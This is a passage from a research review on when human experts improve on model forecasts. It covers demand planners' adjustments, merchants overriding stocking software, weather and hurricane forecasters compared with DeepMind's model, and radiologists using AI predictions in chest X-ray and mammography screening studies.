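Halving every change limited the damage from increases but lost much of the benefit of reductions. The fitted weights beat the planners in all four groups and the software in three. In the fourth, the manufacturers' increases, they roughly matched the software on mean error and did slightly better on median error. This is synergy, and as with the stock analysts, it depended on using a formula to set the weight given to human judgement.

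The formula also lowered the software's own forecasts by about a tenth, so some of the retailer's improvement came from correcting a model that predicted too high, not from the planners.

Such a correction might also stop working once a company used it. Planners who know that a formula will halve their increases could double them or stop making them carefully.

### What planners knew that the software lacked

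In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024) used one method to analyse a larger set of about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, and the results varied between datasets. Increases were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while reductions, particularly large ones, usually improved them. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias again made them more accurate.

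"Just over half" is a share of products, so it doesn't show whether the gains were larger than the losses. More importantly, there was only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. They seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative.

This is hard to reconcile with the manufacturers' near-perfect weight on reductions, unless many of those reductions corrected faults that better software would not have had. There are signs that they did. None of the four companies had tuned its software for the best results. At the retailer, repeating the previous period's sales would have been more accurate than either the software or the planners. For the forecasts its planners lowered, the mean error was 40.9 percent for the software, 28.5 percent for the planners and 24.5 percent for repeating the previous period's sales. The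 planners' reductions greatly improved on a poor model's forecasts, but they do not show that the planners knew anything beyond the sales history.

The manufacturers' reductions are more impressive, because the planners' mean error was 26.6 percent, well below the 41.4 percent from using the last figure as the forecast. This comparison doesn't show how a well-tuned model would have done.

The 2006 version also directly tests the effect of noise. The researchers split each company's products into those with steadier and more erratic sales, and found that changes helped more when sales were steadier. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. The reported statistics imply that the steadiness of sales explained less than a tenth of 1 percent of the variation in how much a change helped or hurt. The size of the change, which the researchers treated as a sign of how reliable the planner's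 information was, explained about 1 percent at the manufacturers and half that at the retailer.

Both measures are imperfect. Erratic sales are not all noise, because promotions make sales erratic and a planner who knows about them can predict their effects. Large changes to a forecast may reflect confidence more than good information. These problems limit what the test can show, but it gives more support to the view that information matters than to the view that noise does.

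### Why frequent results did not make planners better

The drug company's planners had plenty of results to judge their adjustments by. They changed about 90 forecasts a month, so in less than five months they had enough to tell a 55 percent success rate from chance. They would have needed more time if one event affected many products at once, but still far less than the decades that an investor or judge might need.

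Yet planners seem to have learned little from their mistakes. After the manufacturers' planners changed a forecast in the wrong direction, 33 percent of their changes in the next period were also in the wrong direction, about the same as the 32 percent for all their changes. Some products may be harder to forecast than others, which would hide a little learning.

Poor records are one likely reason. Planners saw whether sales were above or below the final forecast, but their software gave them no reliable summary of how often their changes had improved its forecasts. They had plenty of feedback on the task but very little on the model's errors. A planner who raises a forecast from 1,000 to 1,400 and sees sales of 1,150 may remember a disappointing promotion and not realise, without better records, that the software's forecast was closer.

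Companies rarely kept useful records of why planners changed forecasts. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69 percent said their company recorded the reasons, but Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Three had a notes feature in their software, but the planners could not use their own notes to explain their changes. They therefore guessed the effect of each promotion anew, when the effects of the last five similar promotions would have been a better starting point.

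Better records may not be enough to stop unnecessary adjustments. In a laboratory experiment by Lim and O'Connor that Fildes and colleagues describe, people kept making them even though a display showed that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. They had no private information, so the right response was to leave the forecast alone. Real planners sometimes do have such information, which makes it even easier for them to explain away a bad record.

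Planners also react too much to recent results. Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, suggest that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt a change. The error could mean that demand has shifted, but it could also be chance, and people easily find explanations for chance events. In review meetings, staff at the four companies discussed the latest movements in sales graphs in great detail and often ignored older data. Some companies fitted their software to only the last six months of sales, which made its forecasts worse and gave planners more to correct.

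Planners also missed errors that repeated. At the retailer, an error in one week strongly predicted an error in the same direction the next week. Part of this was deliberate, because the planners were adding spare stock, but a simple correction based on the last error would still have brought their numbers closer to actual sales.

Some planners had reasons to leave errors uncorrected. The drug company preferred forecasts that were too high to ones that were too low. Strategic Finance's *Demand Forecasts in Organizational Planning* describes a business where planners had to divide scarce ingredients among several products. A sales manager there had a reason to inflate a product's forecast to secure more of its ingredients. More feedback will not correct a bias that benefits the forecaster, but a company could remove the incentive by asking the manager for two separate numbers, expected sales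 and desired stock.

### Merchants who overrule a stocking tool

The studies above compare forecasts before and after planners chose to change them, but they don't show how profits would change if a company took away planners' power to do so. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested this at a US retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software selected poorly selling parts to remove from particular stores, and the merchants responsible for the stock rejected more than half of its choices.

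George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that, for 12 months, the company followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random, across more than 30,000 products. Unlike the lending experiment with the slider, this experiment included stores where the software's decision stood. Overrides cut profits by 5.77 percent.

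The effect on profits varied widely between products. The overrides raised profits by more than 23 percent for new parts with growing sales, but lowered them for parts with stable or falling sales, which made up most of the company's parts.

New parts have little sales history for software to learn from, but the merchants could also learn about them from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts from a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore learns which parts fail before the retailer sells many of them. In interviews, merchants said they often talked to suppliers about this. For an older part, the retailer's own records already contained most of what a supplier could tell them, and merchants who adjusted the forecast were probably just reluctant to give up a familiar product.

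This fits the prediction that people help most where the model has little data, but the merchants also had private information about the same products, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A company could test them by giving the software the suppliers' early sales figures and checking whether the merchants still improved its forecasts.

### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

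A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele let merchants change the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used to work out what to stock. This raised profits by 4.92 percent compared with leaving the merchants out.

The researchers derive the half-the-adjustment condition in their web appendix and check it against the results. The merchants' changes had a variance of 2,361, and their covariance with what the software had missed was 2,065. That is well above half of 2,361, so the changes reduced the variance of the forecast errors, by 1,768. The best share of each change to apply was about 87 percent, far higher than for the increases in the four-company study. Correcting an overall bias contributed almost nothing to the improvement, so the merchants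 must have known which forecasts to move.

New products again stood out, because the merchants cut the mean squared error for these by about 60 percent but left it almost unchanged for established ones. New products made up only 521 of the 17,476 in the experiment, however, and the merchants also raised profits on high-earning established products. The top fifth of products by the previous year's earnings accounted for 97 percent of the total gain in profit. The changes reduced profits on some of the lower-earning products.

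Merchants changed the forecasts for about four-fifths of established products whether the products earned much or little, but the squared error fell only for the high earners. The researchers think merchants tried harder when more money was at stake. If they are right, a company could get most of the benefit by asking merchants to review far fewer products.

Merchants raised profits more on parts from large suppliers than on parts from small ones, with no detectable difference in how much they improved accuracy. An error costs more on a high-margin part than on a low-margin one, so forecast errors alone can be a misleading measure of planners' value.

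We can't be sure why one experiment found a loss and the other a gain. A merchant who changes a forecast can express a mild opinion and leave the stocking decision to the algorithm, whereas rejecting a removal is all or nothing. Mistakes in changing forecasts would therefore do less harm. But the products and the software's task also differed, and nobody randomly assigned merchants to one form of discretion or the other.

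### Planners and machine-learning forecasts

The software in the four-company study was simple, and newer systems leave planners less to correct. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) studied 30 million machine-learning forecasts from 2019 at a large European retailer, each for one product in one store on one day. KLU, the university where two of them worked, reports in *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* that planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average, partly because planners were again too optimistic.

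Planners seem to notice when forecasting software improves. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) used about 575,000 observations to follow a multinational retailer as it moved from a traditional model to an AI system. Planners made smaller changes as the forecasts got better, which is appropriate because there was less error to correct. This is some evidence of learning from feedback, though a planner can learn that a model is good in general without learning which of its forecasts are wrong.

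The researchers also ran two laboratory experiments in which people saw forecasts of the same quality with different labels. When the forecasts were poor, people changed them more if they believed an AI system had produced them. John Aloysius, one of the researchers, thinks people expect more of AI, so its errors disappoint them more. The label doesn't help predict the size of the next error, so some of the extra change was a mistake.

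Other researchers have tried to keep planners' information while giving them less control. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) reports that reducing the planner's part in the process gave similar accuracy to traditional methods and saved 38 percent of planning time in an online experiment. In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights on the planner's judgement and the model's prediction. It bases the weights on a record of past results, which the planners in the four companies lacked. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, this was more accurate than letting planners change the forecast directly.

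## Weather forecasters who correct computer forecasts

Unlike the sales planners, weather services keep a record of the computer's forecast, the forecaster's version and the weather that followed, so they can work out within hours or days whether a change helped. The feedback is also complete, because they observe the weather whatever anyone predicted.

Computer forecasts are hard to improve on. Weather models use measurements of the atmosphere to calculate how it will develop, and they have become much more accurate over the decades. According to *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014), by about 2012 a forecast of the daily high temperature made seven days ahead was as accurate as one made three days ahead in the late 1980s.

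Noise grows as forecasters look further ahead. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts for Atlantic storms in 2025 missed the storm's position by an average of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at five days. If noise makes human changes harmful, forecasters should do worse relative to the models at longer range.

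But forecasters also have less private information at longer range. A radar image that arrives after the model has started running can improve a forecast for this afternoon, but is little help for next week. If forecasters improve on the model less at longer range, the cause could be more noise or less private information.

### How forecasters change and score a forecast

Novak and his colleagues at the Weather Prediction Center, which makes national forecasts for the United States, describe how its forecasters worked in 2012. To predict temperatures three to seven days ahead, a forecaster chose how much weight to give each of several models, and software blended their forecasts. The forecaster could then edit the result at 448 places, and the software spread those edits across the map.

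Before the blending, software had already corrected each model for its recent errors, using the formula

new correction = 0.98 × old correction + 0.02 × latest error

If a model starts running 5 degrees too warm, correction software that updates once a day takes about 34 days to remove half of the error. A forecaster who notices the problem sooner and knows its cause can remove the remaining error immediately. But the software uses the same results as the forecaster and applies them every time.

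Forecasters predicted rainfall by drawing lines on a map joining places where they expected equal amounts. They relied mainly on recent observations for the first 6 to 12 hours, and almost entirely on their own blends of the models beyond 36 hours.

The Center scores temperature forecasts by their average error and rain forecasts by a *threat score*. This is the number of places where forecasters correctly predicted heavy rain, divided by the number where they predicted it, it fell, or both. If they predict an inch of rain in 100 map squares and it falls in 40 of those and 20 others, the threat score is 40 ÷ 120, or 0.33. The score ignores places that were obviously going to stay dry.

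### Better than one model, but not better than several

For an inch of rain on the first day ahead, the forecasters' threat scores over two decades were 20 to 40 percent higher than those of two American models. Between 2008 and 2012, their scores were 5 to 15 percent higher than those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose model was the best of the three. For temperature, the forecasters' average error was 4 to 5 percent smaller than that of statistical guidance based on one of the American models, even though they issued their forecasts four hours before that guidance was ready.

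These gains did not shrink steadily as the forecasts looked further ahead. For an inch of rain, the forecasters improved on the main American model by about as much on the third day as on the first.

However, the forecasters did no better than a corrected average of many model runs. For forecasts of an inch of rain in 2012, their scores were statistically indistinguishable from the average's on the first and third days. Software could produce the average about an hour before the forecasters' deadline for the first day. For temperatures five to seven days ahead, a corrected average of the European Centre's runs was significantly more accurate than the forecasters. Novak and colleagues write that these results raise the question of whether human superiority has ended.

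Mass and Baars (2005), in *The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts*, had reached a similar conclusion about local forecasters. They compared a year of temperature and rain forecasts for 29 places in the United States. The computer forecasts came from *model output statistics*, formulas that use past errors to turn a weather model's raw output into a forecast for a particular place. A simple average of three such forecasts was at least as good as the human forecasts at nearly all the locations, and an average weighted by past accuracy was better still.

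Baars, Mass and Albright's preliminary analysis, *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, compared forecasters at 30 places with four statistical forecasts, and with the average of the four, between July and early November 2003. The table shows average errors in degrees Fahrenheit.

| Temperature forecast | Forecasters | Best single statistical forecast | Average of the four |
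|---|---|---|---|
| High, first day | 2.04 | 2.39 | 2.10 |
| Low, second day | 2.26 | 2.30 | 2.10 |
| High, second day | 2.51 | 2.90 | 2.52 |
| Low, third day | 2.60 | 2.58 | 2.43 |

Across all temperature forecasts, the forecasters' errors were 8 percent smaller than those of the best single source but 3 percent larger than those of the average of the sources. The forecasters roughly matched the average on daytime highs and did worse on overnight lows. In this short sample, whether the forecast was for a high or a low mattered more than how far ahead it was made.

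An average of several models can beat forecasters even when each model alone does worse than they do, because the models' errors partly cancel. The four sources had a typical error of about 2.6 degrees on their own, and averaging them cut it to 2.29. A forecaster who looks at several models and chooses a value in between gets some of the same benefit. When a forecaster beats a single model, much of the apparent skill may therefore be information from the other models, which software can also use.

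Like the studies of clinicians and formulas, these comparisons do not show whether the forecasters could have improved the average by adjusting it. To find out, a weather service would have to give forecasters the average as a starting point and score each change they made.

The US National Weather Service has since moved towards this arrangement. According to training material from UCAR, a consortium of US universities, the service created its National Blend of Models to give local forecasters a skilful common starting point. A record of the forecasters' changes to the blend would be a much better measure of human judgement.

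Weather forecasters also seem to learn from a model's errors, which the sales planners hardly did. The Weather Prediction Center's lead over the European rain forecasts nearly doubled in five years. Novak and colleagues attribute this partly to managers who encouraged forecasters to start from the most accurate sources and make changes only when confident. Improvements in the other models that forecasters used may also have helped, so the trend only suggests that the forecasters learned.

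### Unusual weather

Forecasters often argue that their main contribution is recognising when a model is badly wrong, and that averages over ordinary days hide this. Novak and colleagues found some support for this in temperature forecasts. Forecasters' small changes to the statistical guidance reduced its error by about 5 percent, while changes of at least 8 degrees Fahrenheit were usually in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15 percent. Sales planners also did better with large changes than with small ones.

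However, the guidance in that comparison came from a single model. Baars and colleagues looked at days when the temperature moved by at least 10 degrees from the day before. The forecasters' average error was 3.64 degrees, about the same as the best single source's 3.63, while the average of the four sources had an error of 3.48. Over their full year, Mass and Baars found that forecasters did best relative to the statistical guidance on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal for the season. Both findings fit the idea that forecasters have private information about the near future and unusual conditions, but a sudden change in temperature isn't enough by itself to give them an advantage.

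Severe weather is harder for everyone to forecast. Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters are better at predicting temperature and precipitation than hail. One possible reason is that forecasters see too few cases to learn from. A forecaster who faces ten serious hail threats a year would need 40 years to collect 400 results. Hail can also fall where nobody reports it, so a correct warning may look like a false alarm. The other possible reason is that the available cues are weak, in which case even thousands of results would not make anyone very accurate.

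Forecasts of heavy rain partly separate the effect of rare cases from the effect of weak cues. Days with three inches of rain are equally rare at any lead time, but the cues are much better one day ahead than three. One day ahead, the Weather Prediction Center's forecasters significantly outperformed the European model in 2011 and 2012, and the main American model in 2012. Three days ahead, they had no significant advantage over any of the models. A shortage of cases can't explain that difference, so weak cues must be at least part of the problem. Even one day ahead, the forecasters only matched the corrected average.

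Forecasts of extreme rain have also become more accurate, even though such rain has remained rare. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, or NOAA, reports that between 2001 and 2011 the Center's forecasts improved faster for extreme rain than for lighter rain. This again suggests that better cues can help when cases are few. But a weak cue takes more cases to learn, so having few cases can do more harm when cues are weak. For hail, a weather service could let forecasters practise on hundreds of past storms and show them the result after each one. If they improved a lot, too little practice would be part of the explanation.

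### Hurricane forecasters and machine learning

Since these studies, developers have built models that forecast the weather using patterns learned from past weather, instead of calculating it from the laws of physics. The National Hurricane Center began using such models in its operations in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues compared the Center's official forecasts with those of a Google DeepMind system, which averages many slightly different forecasts. They used versions of the system's forecasts that the Center's forecasters could have consulted before issuing their own, although some machine-learning forecasts did not always arrive on time.

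| Average error in 2025 | One day ahead | Three days ahead | Five days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic position, forecasters (nautical miles) | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic position, DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific position, forecasters (nautical miles) | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific position, DeepMind | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic wind speed, forecasters (knots) | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
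| Atlantic wind speed, DeepMind | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, forecasters (knots) | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, DeepMind | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |

DeepMind was generally better at predicting where a storm would go. In the Atlantic, its position errors were 15 to 18 percent smaller than the forecasters' one and three days ahead, but slightly larger five days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the two were equally accurate one day ahead, and DeepMind's errors were 22 percent smaller five days ahead. If noise alone determined how well people perform against a model, we would expect the same pattern in both oceans. The five-day results come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many of them about the same storms, so they are less certain than the others.

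How well the forecasters did again depends on what they are compared with. In one-day forecasts for the Atlantic, their error in a storm's position was 65 percent smaller than that of a simple formula based on the storm's current motion and the paths of past storms. It was 32 percent smaller than the main American model's and about 1 percent smaller than that of a corrected average of several models, but 18 percent larger than that of DeepMind's model.

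Forecasters did better on wind speed. They matched DeepMind in the Atlantic and had smaller errors than DeepMind in the Pacific. Three days ahead, no model or average in the comparison had a smaller error than the forecasters in either ocean. This is impressive because the best alternative was different in each ocean, and the forecasters had to decide which sources to trust before they knew the results. At some other lead times, though, a model or an average did better.

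People may also still have an advantage over models when storms strengthen suddenly. The Center defines rapid intensification as a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Between 2023 and 2025, its forecasters detected more cases in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific than the models they were compared with. When rapid intensification was happening or had been forecast, the official wind forecasts for the Atlantic had smaller errors than the models at almost every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, some models and model averages did better beyond 36 hours.

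Most of those forecasts predate DeepMind's system, so they don't show that people predict rapid intensification better than it does. There were 23 episodes in the Atlantic in 2025, and it may take several seasons to find out whether people do better. Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica that October, is only one example. Five days before landfall, the Center predicted that it would strengthen rapidly into a category 4 hurricane, according to NOAA slides. DeepMind's forecasts of its path were comparable to the official ones or slightly better, according to the same slides.

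### A second season with the new models

In 2025, forecasters had no record from earlier seasons for judging how far to trust DeepMind's system. They had one by 2026, but still predicted where storms would go less accurately than the system did. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), from the Florida television station Local 10, reports unofficial figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center. Across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's position errors at five days were as much as 30 percent smaller than those of the official forecasts. DeepMind and the official forecasts were about equally accurate on wind speed, and the corrected average of several models was the most accurate.

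In 2025, DeepMind's five-day position errors were about 6 percent smaller than the forecasters' over the Atlantic and eastern Pacific combined. The two years had different storms and the 2026 season was not over, so we can't conclude that forecasters had become worse relative to DeepMind's system. But a year of clear feedback had evidently not been enough for them to match it.

The Center's forecasters may not have been trying only to minimise error. A model's forecast can jump back and forth every few hours, and a city can't start and stop an evacuation each time. The Center therefore changes its forecast gradually, knowing it will lose some accuracy. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller position errors overall, but its predicted path moved back and forth while the official one shifted steadily east. Franklin thought the official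 forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

Such stability could matter more to an emergency manager than a few miles of accuracy. But software could also provide it, for example by moving the forecast only part of the way towards each new result. A fair comparison would measure the error and stability of both the official forecast and a smoothed version of DeepMind's.

Some of the new models still have faults that a forecaster can easily correct. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in 2025 the European Centre's machine-learning model had smaller position errors than the official forecasts but no skill at predicting wind speed. It greatly underestimated strong winds, and anyone who knew this could have improved its forecasts. In August 2026, its developers added a correction to its single-run forecasts. In tests on the previous year's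 storms, the correction cut the wind error to a third. If it works as well on new storms, forecasters will have much less to fix.

### What forecasters still contribute

Forecasters' written discussions may contain information that a model could use. Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions*, trained models to predict hurricane wind speeds from 13 measurements of each storm and its surroundings, with and without the National Hurricane Center's published discussions. For storms in 2022 and 2023, adding the discussions reduced the average error of predictions made one day ahead from 9.89 to 8.90 knots.

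This resembles the study in which software learned how much weight to give stock analysts' forecasts. It is weaker evidence of private information, because the forecasters had already seen other models' predictions and could repeat them in their discussions. They also published the discussions at least three hours after the time of the other data. Azizi and colleagues warn against treating the result as a gain a weather service would get in practice. A harder test would add the discussions to DeepMind's forecasts and the corrected average, using only information available at the same time.

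We also can't infer from hurricane results whether people still improve everyday forecasts of rain and temperature. According to *AICON* (2026), forecasters in Germany have been comparing a machine-learning model called AICON with conventional models in their daily work since September 2025. Their assessments record what they think of the model and can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in average scores, but they don't measure whether forecasters improve the model's forecasts by changing them.

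## Doctors reading medical images with a model

A radiologist who reads a scan as healthy may never learn whether the patient was ill, whereas hurricane forecasters know within days whether a storm went where they expected. Researchers also often struggle to establish the right answer for a scan, even though the evidence is in the image and the patient either has the disease or doesn't. Doctors and models learn from different versions of that answer.

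### Who decides what the right answer was

For most chest conditions, no test gives a definitive answer. Short of surgery or an autopsy, for example, doctors can confirm an enlarged heart only by imaging. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) therefore judged radiologists against a panel of five chest specialists, who read each X-ray along with the patient's history. A condition counted as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50 percent. Other reasonable ways of setting the standard changed up to one answer in nine, so some apparent errors in this task are disagreements between experts.

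Breast screening has a firmer standard, because a biopsy can confirm cancer. But doctors only take biopsies from women they have recalled for more tests, and the cancers they miss are found later, if at all. The longer a study follows women, the more missed cancers it finds and the less accurate its radiologists appear. Of six studies compared in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), two counted only cancers that screening had found, which leaves out interval cancers, those that appear between two rounds of screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) used 39 months of follow-up in Britain and found that the first radiologist to read each mammogram had caught only 43.7 percent of the cancers.

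A radiologist's feedback is therefore mostly one-sided. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from MASAI, a large Swedish trial. At the rates in its control group, two radiologists who screened 5,000 women would find about 25 cancers, and about 9 other women would develop interval cancers. The radiologists would soon hear about the 25 but might never hear about the 9 unless someone went back to check. Some of those 9 tumours would not have been visible at screening.

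Developers can collect some of the missing results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes Vara MG, a German system built using more than 2 million images. Its developers took labels from biopsies and radiologists' reports, and used women's later screenings to confirm that images labelled normal were normal. A model can therefore learn from outcomes that the original reader never saw. But radiologists also marked suspicious areas on more than 200,000 of the images, so the model may have learned to overlook some of what they overlook.

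### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues studied whether radiologists have useful information that an AI system lacks, and how well they use its predictions. They recruited 227 professionals, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and gave them cases from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI system, CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 chest X-rays and made its predictions from the image alone.

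The radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with no other information, with the AI system's probabilities, with the patient's history, and with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible medical condition, the radiologists estimated its probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

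Radiologists differ greatly in skill, so the researchers compared each one's work under different conditions. In one version of the experiment, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients' images once under each of four conditions. They waited at least two weeks before rereading a patient's images, so they had time to forget the earlier reading.

On its own, the AI system scored 0.85 on the accuracy measure that researchers also use for pretrial risk scores. It was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. A formula that combined the radiologists' readings with the AI predictions scored 0.88, so there was some room for synergy. The researchers fitted that formula to the same cases they scored it on, so its score may be slightly too high.

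Seeing the patient's history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4.0 percent closer to the panel's answers. Seeing the AI predictions made no significant difference to accuracy on average, although the radiologists did take them into account. Their probabilities moved 18.3 percent closer to the AI system's, and they took about 4 percent longer over each case. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy didn't significantly change the results.

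The patient's history is a good example of private information. A cloudy patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pneumonia is likely, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. This advantage may not last. Developers left histories out mainly because removing patients' identities from written notes takes a lot of work, and a future model could use the histories. The panel had also seen them, which made it easier for a radiologist who had seen them to agree with the panel.

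The average effect of the AI predictions was close to zero because they helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI system gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. The predictions also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced it for those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. About 48 percent of radiologists did better with the predictions.

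### Why good predictions did not help

Someone who combined evidence correctly would not, on average, become less accurate when given more of it. To work out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues used a standard formula for how people change their minds:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Odds are the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that they don't, so a probability of 20 percent is odds of 0.25. If b and d are both 1, and the AI evidence includes only what the radiologist didn't already know, the formula gives the correct answer. If b is below d, the radiologist gives the AI evidence too little weight relative to their own.

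The researchers had each radiologist's assessments of the same patients with and without AI help. They trained an algorithm to predict the panel's answer from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's predictions. They used it to work out how much each radiologist should have changed their assessment after seeing the AI's predictions, and compared this with the actual change.

The researchers tested three versions of the formula. In the version that fitted best, radiologists treated the AI prediction as unrelated to their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. They gave the AI evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own reading 0.88. The other two versions, in which radiologists allowed for the overlap, fitted much worse, scoring 32.2 and 29.3 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 3.3 for the best version.

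A radiologist who gives the AI evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough, so underweighting can't by itself explain why some readings got worse. Treating the AI evidence as separate from their own can move radiologists in the wrong direction. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 60 percent while the AI system puts it at 30 percent. Since both used the same image, the lower figure may mean that the radiologist has read too much into a faint shadow, and the right answer might be 45 percent. But 30 percent is three times the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats it as new evidence will become more confident that the patient has the condition. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would end up at 67 percent.

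This is the double counting described by Amin and colleagues, and it seems to have been common. In 22.5 percent of readings, treating the AI prediction as separate evidence would have pushed the radiologist the wrong way, and seeing the prediction increased the average error by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1 percent, the theory predicted an improvement, and the error fell by 9.5 points. In the rest, radiologists would have moved the right way but possibly too far, and the error rose by 3.2 points. Together these effects almost cancel out.

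The researchers measured the harm from uncertain predictions directly, but the exact weights are less certain. To estimate them, the researchers had to assume that a radiologist's stated probabilities captured everything relevant that the radiologist had seen in the image. They also hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate study of how people use AI advice, also found that people gave the advice too little weight.

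The radiologists had seen fifty examples of the AI system's output before they started, which is very little experience compared with years of practice. Few of them thought the system inaccurate. The experiment didn't test whether they would have used its predictions better after months of seeing when it was right and wrong.

### MASAI and PRAIM

Screening trials measure what happens to real patients, but they usually compare doctors who have AI help with doctors who don't. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk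 ones.

In earlier results, reported in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent less reading and found 29 percent more cancers. Gommers and colleagues then counted 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers in the AI group to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20 percent more, so the result met their standard.

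Screening also found a larger share of the known cancers in the AI group, 80.5 percent compared with 73.8 percent. In both groups, about 98.5 percent of women without cancer got the right result.

These figures are good, but the gain in cancers found overstates the benefit. The reported rates imply that radiologists in the AI group found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared between screenings. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. The trial's clearest result is that radiologists could do much less reading with no sign that more cancers were missed.

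PRAIM was larger but not randomised. Eisemann and colleagues followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, where 119 radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the Vara MG software. It tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5 percent. If a radiologist read one of these as normal, the software showed a warning and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the decision or reject the warning.

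Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent. They recalled slightly fewer women. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become dangerous, made up about 0.6 of the extra cancers per 1,000 women. The comparison also needed a large statistical correction, because some radiologists used the software for mammograms it had tagged as normal and switched to their old software for the rest. Several of the researchers work for Vara, which sells the software.

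The safety net gives more direct evidence that the software helped. Radiologists rejected 1,156 of its 2,233 warnings and accepted the other 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody will know how many of the rejections were right until the women have had years of follow-up, so the radiologists got no quick feedback on whether they should have trusted the software.

MASAI and PRAIM both show augmentation, and MASAI also shows a large reduction in workload. Neither can show synergy, because neither had a group in which the software alone decided whom to recall.

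### Dividing the cases

A hospital can avoid having to combine two opinions by assigning some cases to the software and the rest to doctors. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to calculate the best division for cloudy areas in the lungs. The software alone was more accurate than radiologists using it when it gave a very low probability that anything was wrong, but radiologists did better than the software when its prediction was uncertain.

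The best division of work between radiologists and the AI system depends on how bad it is to miss a case. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI system should decide almost everything, because a radiologist's time costs about $10 per patient. If a missed case is extremely costly, radiologists should read 51 percent of the X-rays, most of those without seeing the AI prediction. The most accurate division would reduce errors and save about half the cost of reading, compared with having an unaided radiologist read everything. If radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly, they should see the predictions much more often.

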